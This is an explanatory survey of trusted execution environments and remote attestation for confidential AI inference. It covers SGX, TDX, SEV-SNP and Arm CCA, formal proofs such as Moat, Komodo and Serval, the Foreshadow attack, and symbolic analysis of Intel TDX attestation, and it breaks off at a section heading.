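# Verified trusted execution environments and remote attestation for confidential AI

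## Background: trusted hardware, attestation and formal proof

When a user sends private data to an AI model on a rented server, the server's operator decides which program receives the data and which model processes it, and the user ordinarily has only the operator's word for what these are. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the operating system, from the software that manages virtual machines, and from the operator. Through remote attestation, a TEE gives a remote party signed evidence of what it is running. The industry sells this combination as confidential computing, and it lets the user check that evidence. How reliable the check is depends on the hardware, the firmware and the protocol that carries the evidence, and since about 2015 researchers have tried to settle parts of that question by mathematical proof.

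Disk encryption protects stored data, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects data on the network, but a prompt sits in memory as plaintext while a model processes it, as Kerner notes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). Operators do not always keep their promises about that plaintext. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore reports planting canary tokens (fake secrets whose later use reveals a leak) in two million AI prompts. The exercise uncovered three breaches at providers, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored customers' zero-data-retention settings. Some companies now offer TEEs as the remedy. The AI company Cohere says that its Model Vault product keeps customers' data from Cohere itself, and Miller notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a private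 inference service.

### Enclaves, confidential VMs and the adversary

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" for data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier criticism that the consortium's terms are imprecise, for instance about whether firmware counts as hardware. This matters because firmware does much of the isolating in several current designs.

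A TEE can be either an enclave or a confidential VM. An enclave protects a single program, or part of one, inside an ordinary operating system. A confidential VM protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor, which is the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines. (Some authors, including Michaud and colleagues, use "enclave" for both.) The choice largely determines the size of the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. An enclave can have a small TCB, but developers usually have to adapt the program and decide correctly which data belongs inside. A confidential VM runs existing software unchanged, but its TCB includes an entire guest operating system. Confidential VMs dominate in the cloud because they are more convenient.

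Four product families matter most for what follows:

- Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions, 2015) creates enclaves. Its first version gave all the enclaves on a machine about 128 MB of protected memory between them, far too little for a large language model, and Intel has since confined SGX to server processors.
- Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions, 2023) creates confidential VMs, which an Intel software module manages from a special processor mode.
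- AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging, 2020) also creates confidential VMs. A separate security processor on the same die generates and holds their keys.
- Arm CCA (Confidential Compute Architecture, 2021) calls its confidential VMs realms. Firmware known as the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) manages them, and the hardware enforces a granule protection table, which records the class of software to which each small block of physical memory belongs.

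All of these designs treat whoever runs the machine as the adversary. Michaud and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host's entire software stack: bootloader, firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, that a malicious hypervisor under SEV-SNP can read and write any host memory, change the tables that map the guest's memory onto physical memory, inject interrupts, pause and snapshot the guest, and control every device the guest talks to.

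SEV-SNP encrypts each guest's memory under a key that the hypervisor never holds, but encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from restoring old ciphertext or swapping encrypted pages, which would make the guest compute on the wrong data. AMD therefore added a reverse map table with one entry for each 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which guest owns the page and the guest address where it belongs. The processor checks the entry whenever the guest accesses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the hardware clears a "validated" bit in the entry, and the guest's next access raises an exception. This is meant to ensure that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an exception.

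The TCB still includes a good deal: a user of SEV-SNP must trust AMD's manufacturing and key management, the security processor's firmware, the cryptographic algorithms and the guest's own code. The cloud company usually owns both the hypervisor and the building. Asad and colleagues point out that the threat model treats the company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes that, as physical host, it will not attach probes to the memory bus. The model also excludes denial of service and most side channels, such as leaks through timing and caches. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation shifts trust to the hardware vendor and the verifier rather than removing the need for it.

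### One attestation, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, has defined terms for the parties in attestation. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine that has to prove something the Attester and what it produces Evidence. In confidential computing, the Evidence is a signed attestation report. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to measure and sign. A Reference Value Provider publishes the values that good software should produce. A Verifier compares the Evidence with those values, and a Relying Party acts on the result.

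One organisation can fill several roles, and the messages can travel by different routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the Attester sends its Evidence to a Verifier and then presents the Verifier's signed result to relying parties. In the "background-check" arrangement, the Attester sends its Evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a Verifier. A client program that checks the report itself is both relying party and Verifier. A user who relies on someone else's Verifier adds that Verifier to the TCB.

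Take an AI service in an SEV-SNP confidential VM. At launch the hypervisor hands the guest's initial memory to the security processor page by page: boot firmware, Linux kernel, initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system), kernel command line, and the starting state of the processor's registers. The security processor encrypts the pages and builds up a measurement, a cryptographic hash that serves as a short fingerprint of everything loaded. In simplified form the rule is

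m′ = H(m ‖ H(component))

where H is the hash function, m the measurement so far, m′ the new one, and ‖ the joining of two strings. The measurement starts at zero, so three components give

m₁ = H(0 ‖ H(firmware))

m₂ = H(m₁ ‖ H(kernel))

m₃ = H(m₂ ‖ H(ramdisk))

If the operator changes one byte of the kernel, H(kernel) changes, which changes m₂ and therefore m₃. To hide the change, the operator would need a different ramdisk that produces the old m₃. That requires finding an input with a prescribed hash, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. Loading the same components in another order also gives a different result.

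AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines each new digest as the SHA-384 hash of a structure that contains the current digest, the SHA-384 hash of the page's contents, the page's type and permissions, and the guest address at which the page will appear. Moving a page therefore changes the digest, just as editing it does. The chain deliberately omits the contents of some pages and records only their location. One of these is a page into which the firmware writes fresh keys for each guest. The chain also omits everything the guest loads after booting, such as file systems it mounts from disk or code it downloads.

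Once the guest is running, the relying party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The guest passes the nonce to the security processor in a 64-byte field whose contents it chooses. Often it fills the field with a hash, which lets it commit to a longer document or to the public key of its TLS connection. The request travels through an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can block but not alter. The security processor then signs an attestation report of about 1 KB, which contains the measurement, the 64 bytes, the guest's launch policy, the firmware versions and an identifier of the chip. The nonce stops an operator from replaying an old report, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that values in the Evidence may be much older than the signature over them. For example, the launch measurement of a guest that booted three weeks ago is three weeks old.

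The verifier next checks the certificate chain. A private key called the attestation key signs the report. The chip normally derives this key from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon and from the firmware version numbers, so the key is specific to one chip running one set of firmware versions. AMD certifies the corresponding public key with an intermediate key for that processor family, and certifies the intermediate key with a root key. The verifier checks each signature and consults AMD's list of revoked certificates. It should carry its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy with a false one.

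A valid chain shows only where the report came from. The verifier must still compare the report's contents with reference values computed in advance from the firmware, kernel and other parts. An outsider can repeat that computation only if the build is reproducible to the byte, since a stray timestamp in one binary changes the whole measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the relying party's work to checking the certificate chain, the measurement and the nonce. In practice, the verifier should also reject firmware older than a chosen minimum and any guest whose policy permits debugging.

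The relying party releases data only after these checks pass. A user's client, for example, then sends the prompt. The owner of a valuable model can use the same procedure to protect it. *RFC 9334* describes a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted copy, only to a device that has passed attestation.

These protections do not work if a deployment bypasses them. Phala, a provider that runs only TEE-based inference, suffered a breach in November 2026. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode.

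### Three kinds of formal result

Attestation identifies software and firmware, but it does not establish that the identified code, or the protocol around it, does what its designers intended. Three kinds of proof are relevant to that question.

A refinement proof relates an implementation to a specification. Suppose the specification of some memory-managing firmware has a table owner(p) for every page p, and permits the operation assign(p, g), which gives page p to guest g, only when p is free. The implementation does the same job with C code and packed bits in an array. The prover defines a relation R that holds when an abstract state a describes a concrete state c, shows that it holds at the start, and then shows for every step of the implementation:

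if R(a, c) and c → c′, then some a′ exists with a → a′ and R(a′, c′)

(The specification's state may also stay unchanged while the code does internal work.) Every behaviour of the code then corresponds to a behaviour that the specification allows. If the C function mistakenly writes entry p + 1 instead of entry p, the resulting memory matches no permitted outcome of assign(p, g), and the proof fails.

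A formal proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which may permit something harmful. The proof also relies on a model of the hardware that describes what each instruction does, how page tables translate addresses, and which accesses the processor blocks. A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct, and a proof for one processor core does not cover two cores calling the firmware at the same time. Proofs commonly model cryptographic routines as ideal functions. Even if a proof shows that a program computes SHA-384 correctly, the strength of SHA-384 remains an assumption.

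Noninterference concerns information. It is the property that what one party can observe does not depend on another party's secrets, and its definition compares two runs of the same system. For an observer O and any two runs r₁ and r₂ of a deterministic system:

if in_O(r₁) = in_O(r₂), then out_O(r₁) = out_O(r₂)

Here in_O stands for the inputs that O supplies or can see, and out_O for everything O observes as a result. The secret inputs may differ between the runs. Suppose O is the hypervisor, and a guest stops and returns a page of memory that held 7 in one run and 9 in the other. If the firmware wipes the page before the hypervisor can read it, the hypervisor reads zero both times and the formula holds. If it doesn't, the hypervisor reads 7 and then 9, and the pair of runs is a counterexample. The same formula expresses integrity when the guest is the observer and the hypervisor's actions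 are the input that varies.

The strict formula is too strong for most useful services, because a server that answers questions about secret data releases something on purpose. Proofs therefore have to specify which releases they permit. What out_O includes matters even more when judging a proof. If the observer in the proof has no clock and cannot see cache behaviour, the theorem does not cover leaks through timing or caches. Many models also let the observer see nothing of encrypted memory, or treat all ciphertexts as alike, so their theorems do not cover leaks through ciphertext. Such leaks were possible on earlier AMD hardware, where encryption was deterministic for a given address. A hypervisor could notice when a guest wrote the same value to the same place again, and Asad and colleagues describe practical attacks that inferred guest data from such patterns. AMD's newer processors have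 a feature that, when enabled, hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

Proving that an implementation refines its specification does not guarantee noninterference. For example, if the specification allows a function to return any bit, an implementation that returns a bit of the guest's key satisfies it. The refinement proof succeeds even though the code leaks part of the key. Researchers who want both properties must either remove such freedom from the specification or prove noninterference directly for the implementation.

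Symbolic protocol analysis is an automated search for attacks on the protocols machines use to exchange messages. It uses a model, usually called Dolev–Yao after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, that assumes perfect cryptography and a network controlled by the attacker. Messages are represented as symbolic expressions rather than strings of bits. The attacker can intercept, block, replay and recombine them, but needs the right key to decrypt a message or produce a signature.

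In a minimal attestation protocol, the client sends a request and the machine returns sign(k, m), where k is the attestation key and m is the measurement. An attacker can record a response from an honest machine, then load altered software and replay the recording. An analysis tool finds this sequence automatically and outputs it. If the client sends a nonce n and expects sign(k, (m, n)), the replay fails, and the tool can prove that whenever a client accepts m for n, the holder of k signed m after the client chose n. The proof covers any number of simultaneous sessions, which testing cannot do, but the general problem is undecidable, so a tool may run forever without producing an answer.

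Symbolic proofs model the hardware as a few rules, typically that the signing key k never leaves the chip and that the chip signs only true measurements. Some analyses relax these rules by giving the attacker selected keys and checking which guarantees still hold. The model doesn't cover weak cryptographic algorithms, certificate parsing errors or firmware bugs, so a protocol with a symbolic proof can still have an insecure implementation.

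### Six separate claims

A remote party who says that a service "passed attestation" may mean any of several claims. Each claim needs different support and can be false even when the ones before it are true.

1. The hardware is genuine. A valid certificate chain supports this for as long as attestation keys stay inside their chips. Asad and colleagues recount how researchers, working purely in software, extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on the first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which was enough to forge reports.

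2. The firmware is a known version. The report lists the versions and the relying party can insist on a minimum. A known version may of course contain a flaw that nobody has yet found.

3. The software at launch is known software. Here the measurement has to match a reference value. The match establishes identity and nothing about quality: a backdoored image produces a perfectly accurate measurement of a backdoored image.

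4. The connection ends in that machine. Asad and colleagues infer this from a hash of the server's TLS key inside the report. The inference is in dispute: SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research that tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks.

5. A particular model handles the data. Model weights are files that a server usually loads after booting, outside the launch measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that covering them takes an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes one that does: its attested image contains the expected hashes of the model's files, and the server starts only after the files match and the graphics processor has passed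 an attestation check of its own.

6. The software has executed correctly since launch. Ordinary attestation does not reach this far. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) contrasts it with "proof of execution", in which the trusted hardware also vouches that a given function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. Without something of that sort, an attacker who breaks into the guest after launch leaves the launch measurement unchanged. The provider NEAR AI met this case in November 2026, when, as Miller relates, an attacker used a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE to run malicious code.

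## The first machine-checked enclaves (2015–2019)

When Intel released SGX in 2015, its manuals described in prose how the processor keeps the operating system out of an enclave's memory. To state and prove this property formally, researchers needed a mathematical model of the processor, a list of what the attacker can do, and a definition of a leak. They first verified individual programs, assuming the hardware isolated them correctly, and then tried to prove the isolation itself.

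### Checking one enclave program

Isolation is of little use if the program inside the enclave leaks its secrets. *Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool that either reports a possible leak in a compiled SGX program or proves that there is none. Its running example is an enclave that holds a secret from a bank and derives one-time passwords from it. To save the secret, the enclave encrypts it under a key supplied by the processor and copies the ciphertext to ordinary memory, where the operating system can write it to disk. In a flawed version, the program reads the number of bytes to copy from a variable that is also in ordinary memory. Even though SGX works as documented, a malicious operating system can increase that number and make the enclave copy out part of its own stack, including the encryption key.

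A hostile operating system can also interrupt the enclave, rewrite page tables and launch other enclaves, and a proof that covered every combination of these actions would be unmanageable. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by proving that, if the launch procedure measures every page of the enclave, nothing the operating system does can affect the enclave more than overwriting all the memory outside it with arbitrary values would. Moat therefore inserts such an overwrite between the program's instructions and analyses the result.

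The analysis labels every register and memory location as secret or public and updates the labels after each instruction. Any value written outside the enclave must be public. The rule also catches indirect leaks. For example, a program that writes 1 to ordinary memory only when a secret equals 42 reveals whether the secret is 42. An automatic solver checks every path through the program and, if one breaks the rule, produces an execution that demonstrates the leak.

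Encryption complicates this, because a ciphertext depends on the secret it encrypts and so counts as secret too. Moat does not analyze cryptography, so its users combine it with ProVerif, a tool for symbolic protocol analysis. In the password example, Moat first proves that the encryption key stays in the enclave. With that as an assumption, ProVerif proves that the encrypted message reveals nothing to a network attacker, and the user can then mark the message as a permitted release. Sinha and colleagues verified four programs of 147 to 575 instructions this way, and each proof took less than a minute.

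These are small programs, and Moat takes a good deal on trust:

- the SGX hardware, which must behave as Intel's manual describes
- the cryptographic library
- the verifier, the solver and the library that models x86 instructions
- the program's control flow, which an attacker must not be able to divert, for example by overwriting a return address

Moat handles only single-threaded enclaves and ignores side channels such as timing and memory access patterns. However, its users do not have to trust the compiler, because Moat analyses the binary.

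### Defining secure remote execution

Two years later, an overlapping group examined the hardware assumption. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) asked what a user should be able to conclude about a program sent to a remote machine, and what the machine must guarantee to justify that conclusion.

"A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves" (2017) describes an enclave program by its initial memory contents and its configuration, which includes its entry point and address range. The paper's model tracks the enclave's private state, its inputs (the memory outside the enclave and any random numbers it requests), its outputs, and the attacker's state. From its initial state, the program has one possible execution for each sequence of inputs. A platform provides secure remote execution of the program if every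 execution on that platform is one of these, and if an attacker who controls the operating system observes only what a specified observation function allows.

This definition allows an attacker who operates the machine to refuse to run e, stop it halfway, or run many copies. The operator also chooses the inputs, so an execution in which a malicious input triggers a bug in e is still in ⟦e⟧. The November 2026 attack on NEAR AI exploited a flaw in the software inside the TEE, so it would not have violated a property of this kind.

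Subramanyan and colleagues split the definition into three properties that are easier to prove.

**Secure measurement.** Two enclaves have the same measurement exactly when they start in the same state:

μ(e₁) = μ(e₂) if and only if E(e₁) = E(e₂) at launch

Enclaves that start in the same state and receive the same inputs must also behave identically.

**Integrity.** Take two runs of the platform, r₁ and r₂, in which e starts in the same state, executes at the same steps and reads the same inputs. The attacker may do entirely different things in the two runs. Then at every step i:

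E(r₁, i) = E(r₂, i) and O(r₁, i) = O(r₂, i)

**Confidentiality.** Now let the enclave's secrets differ between the runs, while the attacker starts in the same state and takes the same actions. If obs gives the same result in both runs whenever the enclave executes, then at every step i:

A(r₁, i) = A(r₂, i)

Integrity and confidentiality are both noninterference properties, where the observer is the enclave for integrity and the attacker for confidentiality. Together with secure measurement, they imply secure remote execution. If the operator launches an altered program, its measurement differs and the user rejects it. If the measurement matches, the launched program starts in the same state as e, so by determinism and integrity its execution belongs to ⟦e⟧. Confidentiality limits the attacker's observations to obs. The argument assumes that nobody can find two programs with the same hash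 or forge the signature on an attestation report.

### The abstract platform and its adversaries

Subramanyan and colleagues defined an idealised machine, the trusted abstract platform, to avoid proving these properties separately for each processor. It has registers, memory, a map from virtual to physical addresses, a cache, and a table owner(p) that records which enclave owns each physical address p. A read or write fails if the address belongs to an enclave other than the current program. Other operations launch, enter, pause, resume and destroy enclaves and produce signed attestation statements.

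One condition on these operations is that a launch fails if two of the enclave's private virtual addresses point to the same physical address. Without this condition, an attacker could build two enclaves with the same measurement, but in one of them, writing to one variable would silently change another. The user would see the expected measurement but get a program that behaves differently.

All the adversaries in the paper can run arbitrary code as the operating system and launch enclaves of their own. They differ in what they can learn from, and the proofs for real designs depend on this choice:

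| Adversary | Sources of information | Sanctum model | SGX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Memory outside the enclave | Proved | Proved |
| MC | The same, plus the state of the cache | Proved | Fails, because enclaves share the cache with other software |
| MCP | The same, plus page-table entries | Proved | Fails, because the operating system can read the enclave's entries |

Sanctum is a processor design from MIT that adds a small amount of hardware to an open-source RISC-V core and leaves most enclave management to a trusted program called a security monitor. A cache consists of many sets, and an address can occupy only one of them. An attacker who fills a set and later finds some of that data evicted learns that someone else used an address belonging to the set. The abstract platform therefore keeps secrets from adversary MC only on this condition:

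if owner(p₁) = e and owner(p₂) ≠ e, then set(p₁) ≠ set(p₂)

Sanctum divides memory into regions that use separate cache sets and gives each region to one enclave at a time. It also stores an enclave's page tables inside the enclave's own region. SGX does neither. On an SGX machine, the operating system can read page-table bits that show which pages an enclave has touched, and researchers had already used these access patterns to extract secrets.

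Subramanyan and colleagues carried the theorem over to the two designs by proving that the Sanctum and SGX models refine the abstract platform, each for the adversaries shown in the table. Refinement does not preserve noninterference in general, but it preserves the properties used here, which require the permitted inputs to fully determine the observed results. The models take about 4,800 lines and the proofs about 4,300, with 935 annotations written by hand. A computer checks everything in under five minutes.

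The proofs concern models of SGX and Sanctum. The SGX model, which follows Intel's programming manual, omits memory encryption and the mechanism for moving enclave pages to and from disk, and assumes that SGX computes measurements correctly. The abstract platform has one core running one thread. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) write in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* that the framework does not apply directly to confidential VMs because they depend on many more interacting components.

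### Moving enclaves into verified software

A proof based on Intel's manual applies to the chip only if the chip matches the manual, and outsiders cannot inspect the microcode that implements SGX. In *Komodo*, Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) responded by taking most of the mechanism out of the hardware. They argued that SGX had become nearly as complex as the core of an operating system but was much harder to change. Intel had specified dynamic memory management for enclaves in October 2014, but three years later it had not announced a processor that supported it.

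Komodo needs only isolated memory, separate privilege levels, a source of randomness and a secret to base attestation on from the hardware. A small monitor, written in assembly language for Arm's TrustZone, implements the rest of the enclave mechanism. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world, where the operating system runs, and a secure world, where the monitor and the enclaves run. The monitor keeps a database of the type and owner of every secure page. The operating system decides which pages to use and when to run each enclave, but it has to make these requests through a set of 12 monitor calls, and the monitor rejects any request that would break the database's rules. Arm later gave firmware a similar role in its confidential-computing architecture, and proofs about that firmware were published from 2022 onward.

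Ferraiuolo and colleagues wrote the specification and a model of 25 Arm instructions in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They wrote the monitor in Vale, a form of assembly language in which the programmer states what must hold before and after each procedure. Vale turns these statements into a candidate proof, which Dafny checks using a solver, so a mistake in Vale cannot make a false proof pass. The proof covers any program inside the enclave, because the model lets enclave code make arbitrary changes to every register and page it can write to.

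The security theorem compares two runs of a monitor call. Let s be the state of the machine, d the page database, and ≈ the relation "looks the same to observer L". If the call takes (s₁, d₁) to (s₁′, d₁′) and (s₂, d₂) to (s₂′, d₂′), then:

if (s₁, d₁) ≈ (s₂, d₂), then (s₁′, d₁′) ≈ (s₂′, d₂′)

For confidentiality, L is an operating system that colludes with a malicious enclave. It sees the ordinary registers, all insecure memory and the colluding enclave's pages, but only the types of other enclaves' data pages. For integrity, L is a trusted enclave, and the theorem shows that outside software cannot change what the enclave sees. The final states meet the same condition as the initial ones, so the result extends to any sequence of calls.

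Because enclaves have to return results, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved a relaxed version of this formula, which lets the operating system learn:

- the type of exception or interrupt that stopped the enclave
- that the enclave chose to exit, and the value it returned
- which spare pages the enclave has put to use or given back

Four axioms permit these releases, each only at specified moments. For instance, a system call's number is held in register R0, and the axiom that releases R0 applies only after a system call, so an ordinary interrupt cannot expose the register's contents. An enclave can still write its secrets to insecure memory, and preventing that is left to tools like Moat.

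The monitor has 2,710 lines of implementation, 4,446 lines of trusted specification and 18,655 lines of proof, or almost seven lines of proof for each line of implementation. The work took about two person-years, including six person-months to add dynamic memory management. That extension supports the paper's argument that verified software can change faster than hardware. Entering and leaving an enclave took 738 processor cycles, compared with about 7,100 reported for SGX, though SGX also encrypts memory.

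The team had earlier written an unverified version in about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. One of its calls takes two free pages, one for a new enclave's records and one for its page table. The code checked that both pages were free but not that they were different, and the team noticed the error only when the proof failed. Testing the verified monitor also revealed bugs, all in trusted or incompletely specified parts. For example, the program that prints the verified instructions as assembly text made some of them use the wrong register.

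Komodo remained a prototype. It runs on one core, leaves side channels out of its threat model, and lets enclaves attest only to other enclaves on the same machine. Its tests ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, which cannot isolate the monitor's memory, so a malicious operating system could have defeated Komodo there. Microsoft's *Project Komodo* repository is now read-only, and the project has no maintainer.

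### Automating the proofs

Most of Komodo's proof consists of annotations that programmers wrote by hand and had to repair when the code changed. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues set out to eliminate these annotations in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019). A developer using Serval writes an interpreter for a processor's instruction set. The interpreter can run a program on ordinary values, but Serval runs it on symbols that stand for every possible value. This produces a formula describing all paths through the program, which a solver checks against the specification. The method works only if every loop has a fixed bound. Enclave monitors usually meet this condition because each call does a limited amount of work.

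Nelson and colleagues, who included one of Komodo's authors, moved Komodo to a RISC-V processor and verified it in about four person-weeks. The new version has 2,310 lines of C and assembly and 1,462 lines of specification, and needs no proof annotations. A solver takes about five minutes to show that the compiled binary meets its specification, and eight more to check the security properties. Because the verification applies to the binary, the developers could use the standard gcc compiler without trusting it.

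The comparison with Komodo's two person-years overstates how much labour Serval saves. Nelson and colleagues started from an existing design and specification, and they ported the earlier C prototype, which has neither attestation nor dynamic memory management. They also proved a different noninterference property, because Komodo's covers enclave executions of unlimited length, which Serval cannot express. Neither property is clearly stronger. Serval's forbids a monitor call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros, while Komodo's would permit one, though Komodo's functional specification rules it out separately. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to tell which bugs each property excludes. Still, the labour saved is large enough to make verification practical for a monitor under active development.

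They tried this on Keystone, an open-source enclave monitor for RISC-V that had no formal specification. They wrote one from their understanding of the design and compared it with the code. Keystone allowed an enclave to create further enclaves, which broke the rule that one enclave must not influence another's state. It also performed a check on page tables that its isolation did not need. Serval then found two errors in the C code, a buffer overflow and an invalid shift operation, which lay on the paths of three monitor calls. Keystone's developers fixed both errors and adopted both design changes. (The paper's total of 18 new bugs also includes those in a part of the Linux kernel unrelated to enclaves.)

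Serval's proofs assume correct hardware, but the project found two bugs in the RISC-V processor it used. One let software at any privilege level read the processor's performance counters, which gave supposedly isolated programs a covert channel. The team changed the monitor to save and restore the counters whenever it switches programs.

### Foreshadow and the real processor

By then, a far more serious hardware flaw had broken SGX. In August 2018, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues disclosed Foreshadow, an attack that reads enclave memory by exploiting speculative execution. To save time, a modern processor starts later instructions before it finishes checking whether earlier ones are allowed. If a check fails, the processor discards the results, but changes to the cache remain.

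The attacker, acting as the operating system, marks an enclave's page as absent in the page tables and then tries to read a byte from it. The read is illegal and eventually fails, but on the affected Intel processors, if the byte is in the innermost cache, the processor briefly passes it to the instructions that follow. Those instructions can use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory to load. The attacker then times a read from each location, and the location that reads fastest reveals the byte.

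SGX keeps its attestation key inside an enclave supplied by Intel, and the researchers extracted that key too. Anyone who held it could sign a report for any measurement without running an enclave, and the valid signature would appear to a remote verifier to come from genuine hardware. Breaking isolation on one machine therefore undermined attestation even for users who had never dealt with that machine. Intel issued microcode updates and replaced the attestation keys so that verifiers could refuse reports from unpatched processors.

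The theorem about the abstract platform is still true. Subramanyan and colleagues had established the second and third links in this chain, where ⊑ means "refines":

real processor ⊑ SGX model ⊑ abstract platform, which provides secure remote execution

The first link was an assumption, and Foreshadow showed it to be false. In the abstract platform, a forbidden read fails before other instructions can use the data. The modelled cache records which addresses it holds but not their contents, so the model cannot represent a cached secret reaching the wrong program. The SGX proof also covered only adversary M, who ignores the cache, whereas Foreshadow's last step depends on cache timing. The failed proof for adversary MC had correctly shown that the shared cache was a weakness, but not that an attacker could read enclave memory directly. Moat, Komodo and Serval rest on the same kind of assumption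 about the processor.

To cover such attacks, a model has to give the attacker more to observe and the processor more ways to behave. Caches enter the observation function, as they did for adversary MC. For timing, the attacker also sees how many cycles each operation takes, and the proof must show that this number does not depend on secrets. For speculation, the model must include instructions that the processor starts and later discards, together with the traces they leave. A paper catalogued by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on cyber-physical systems, defines a property for this last case. Roughly, for any two runs r₁ and r₂ of a program:

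if obs(r₁) = obs(r₂) without speculation, then obs(r₁) = obs(r₂) with speculation

Under this definition, speculative execution must not release any information beyond what the program's ordinary execution releases. According to the abstract, the definition captures all vulnerabilities of this type, but the verification covered several example programs rather than a commercial processor.

More detailed models are also harder to build and to check against a chip. Subramanyan and colleagues noted that to model a core running two threads at once, they would have to include branch predictors, instruction queues and other parts the threads share, many of which manufacturers do not document in detail. They also assumed that only software can change memory, so their platform does not cover the attacks on server memory buses that researchers began demonstrating in 2024.

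## Formal models of attestation protocols (2020–2025)

The proofs about enclaves largely took the attestation report for granted. Subramanyan and colleagues assumed that nobody could forge its signature, and Komodo's enclaves could attest only to one another. On a commercial server, a report passes through several components before it reaches the user, and the attacker controls some of them. If the protocol for delivering the report has a design flaw, the user can receive a false report even when the processor isolates every guest perfectly. Since 2020, researchers have used symbolic protocol analysis to look for such flaws in Intel, Arm and AMD designs.

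### The route of a report

In Intel TDX, a report passes between the guest, the TDX module, the processor, the hypervisor and an enclave. Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer (2022), in *Inconsistencies in Specification of Intel TDX Remote Attestation*, reconstruct the route from Intel's documents. In simplified form:

1. The verifier sends a nonce. The guest hashes it together with a public key of its own and asks the TDX module for a report that contains this hash.
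2. The TDX module hashes its record of the guest, which includes the guest's measurement, and passes both hashes to the processor.
3. The processor adds its own version number and a hash that identifies the TDX module. It then computes a message authentication code (MAC) over all of this. A MAC is a tag that only a holder of a secret key can compute or check, and here the key stays inside the processor.
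4. The TDX module attaches the full record of the guest and returns the report.
5. The guest gives the report to the hypervisor, which forwards it to the quoting enclave, an enclave supplied by Intel.
6. The quoting enclave asks the processor to check the MAC, recomputes the hashes of the attached records, and signs the report with the attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
7. The quote travels back through the hypervisor and the guest to the verifier, along with certificates that lead up to Intel's root key.

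The quoting enclave is necessary because a remote verifier cannot check a MAC without the processor's secret key. The enclave must also recompute the hash of the guest's record, because the MAC covers only that hash. If it checked only the MAC, the hypervisor could start an altered guest, obtain a genuine report on it, and replace the attached record with that of an unaltered guest. The quoting enclave would then sign the unaltered guest's measurement, even though no program had read or changed another's memory.

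### A protocol as a program

To look for such attacks with ProVerif, the tool that Moat's users combined with their own analysis, a researcher writes each participant as a small program called a process. In simplified notation, the minimal attestation protocol with a nonce has two:

```
platform = in(net, n); event produced(m, n);
           out(net, sign(k, (m, n)))

verifier = new n; out(net, n); in(net, r);
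           if r is a valid signature by k on (m, n)
           then event accepted(m, n)
```

Here net is the network, n the nonce, m the measurement and k the attestation key. The events change nothing in the protocol, and the attacker cannot trigger them. They mark points in a run so that the researcher can state the desired property, that a genuine platform produced every report a verifier accepts:

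for all m and n: if accepted(m, n) occurs, then produced(m, n) occurred earlier

Rules define what the Dolev–Yao attacker can do. If att(x) means that the attacker can obtain x, two of them are:

att(k) and att(x) → att(sign(k, x))

att(k) and att(encrypt(k, x)) → att(x)

The model represents perfect cryptography by having no rule that produces a signature without the key. ProVerif translates the processes into rules of the same form and searches for a way to derive a violation. If none exists, the property holds. If ProVerif finds a derivation, it tries to reconstruct an actual attack from it. This sometimes fails, and ProVerif then returns "don't know".

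A verifier process that never accepts anything would satisfy the formula trivially. Sardar and colleagues therefore also checked that a run can reach every part of their TDX model. Their main property has the same shape as the formula above:

for all x: if QuoteVerified(x) occurs, then CPUsentReport(x) occurred earlier

(The second event has a shortened name here.) The variable x contains the hash of the TDX module's details, the hash of the guest's record, and the hash of the nonce and the guest's key. The formula therefore covers the whole route from step 3 to the verifier.

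### Inconsistencies in Intel's specification

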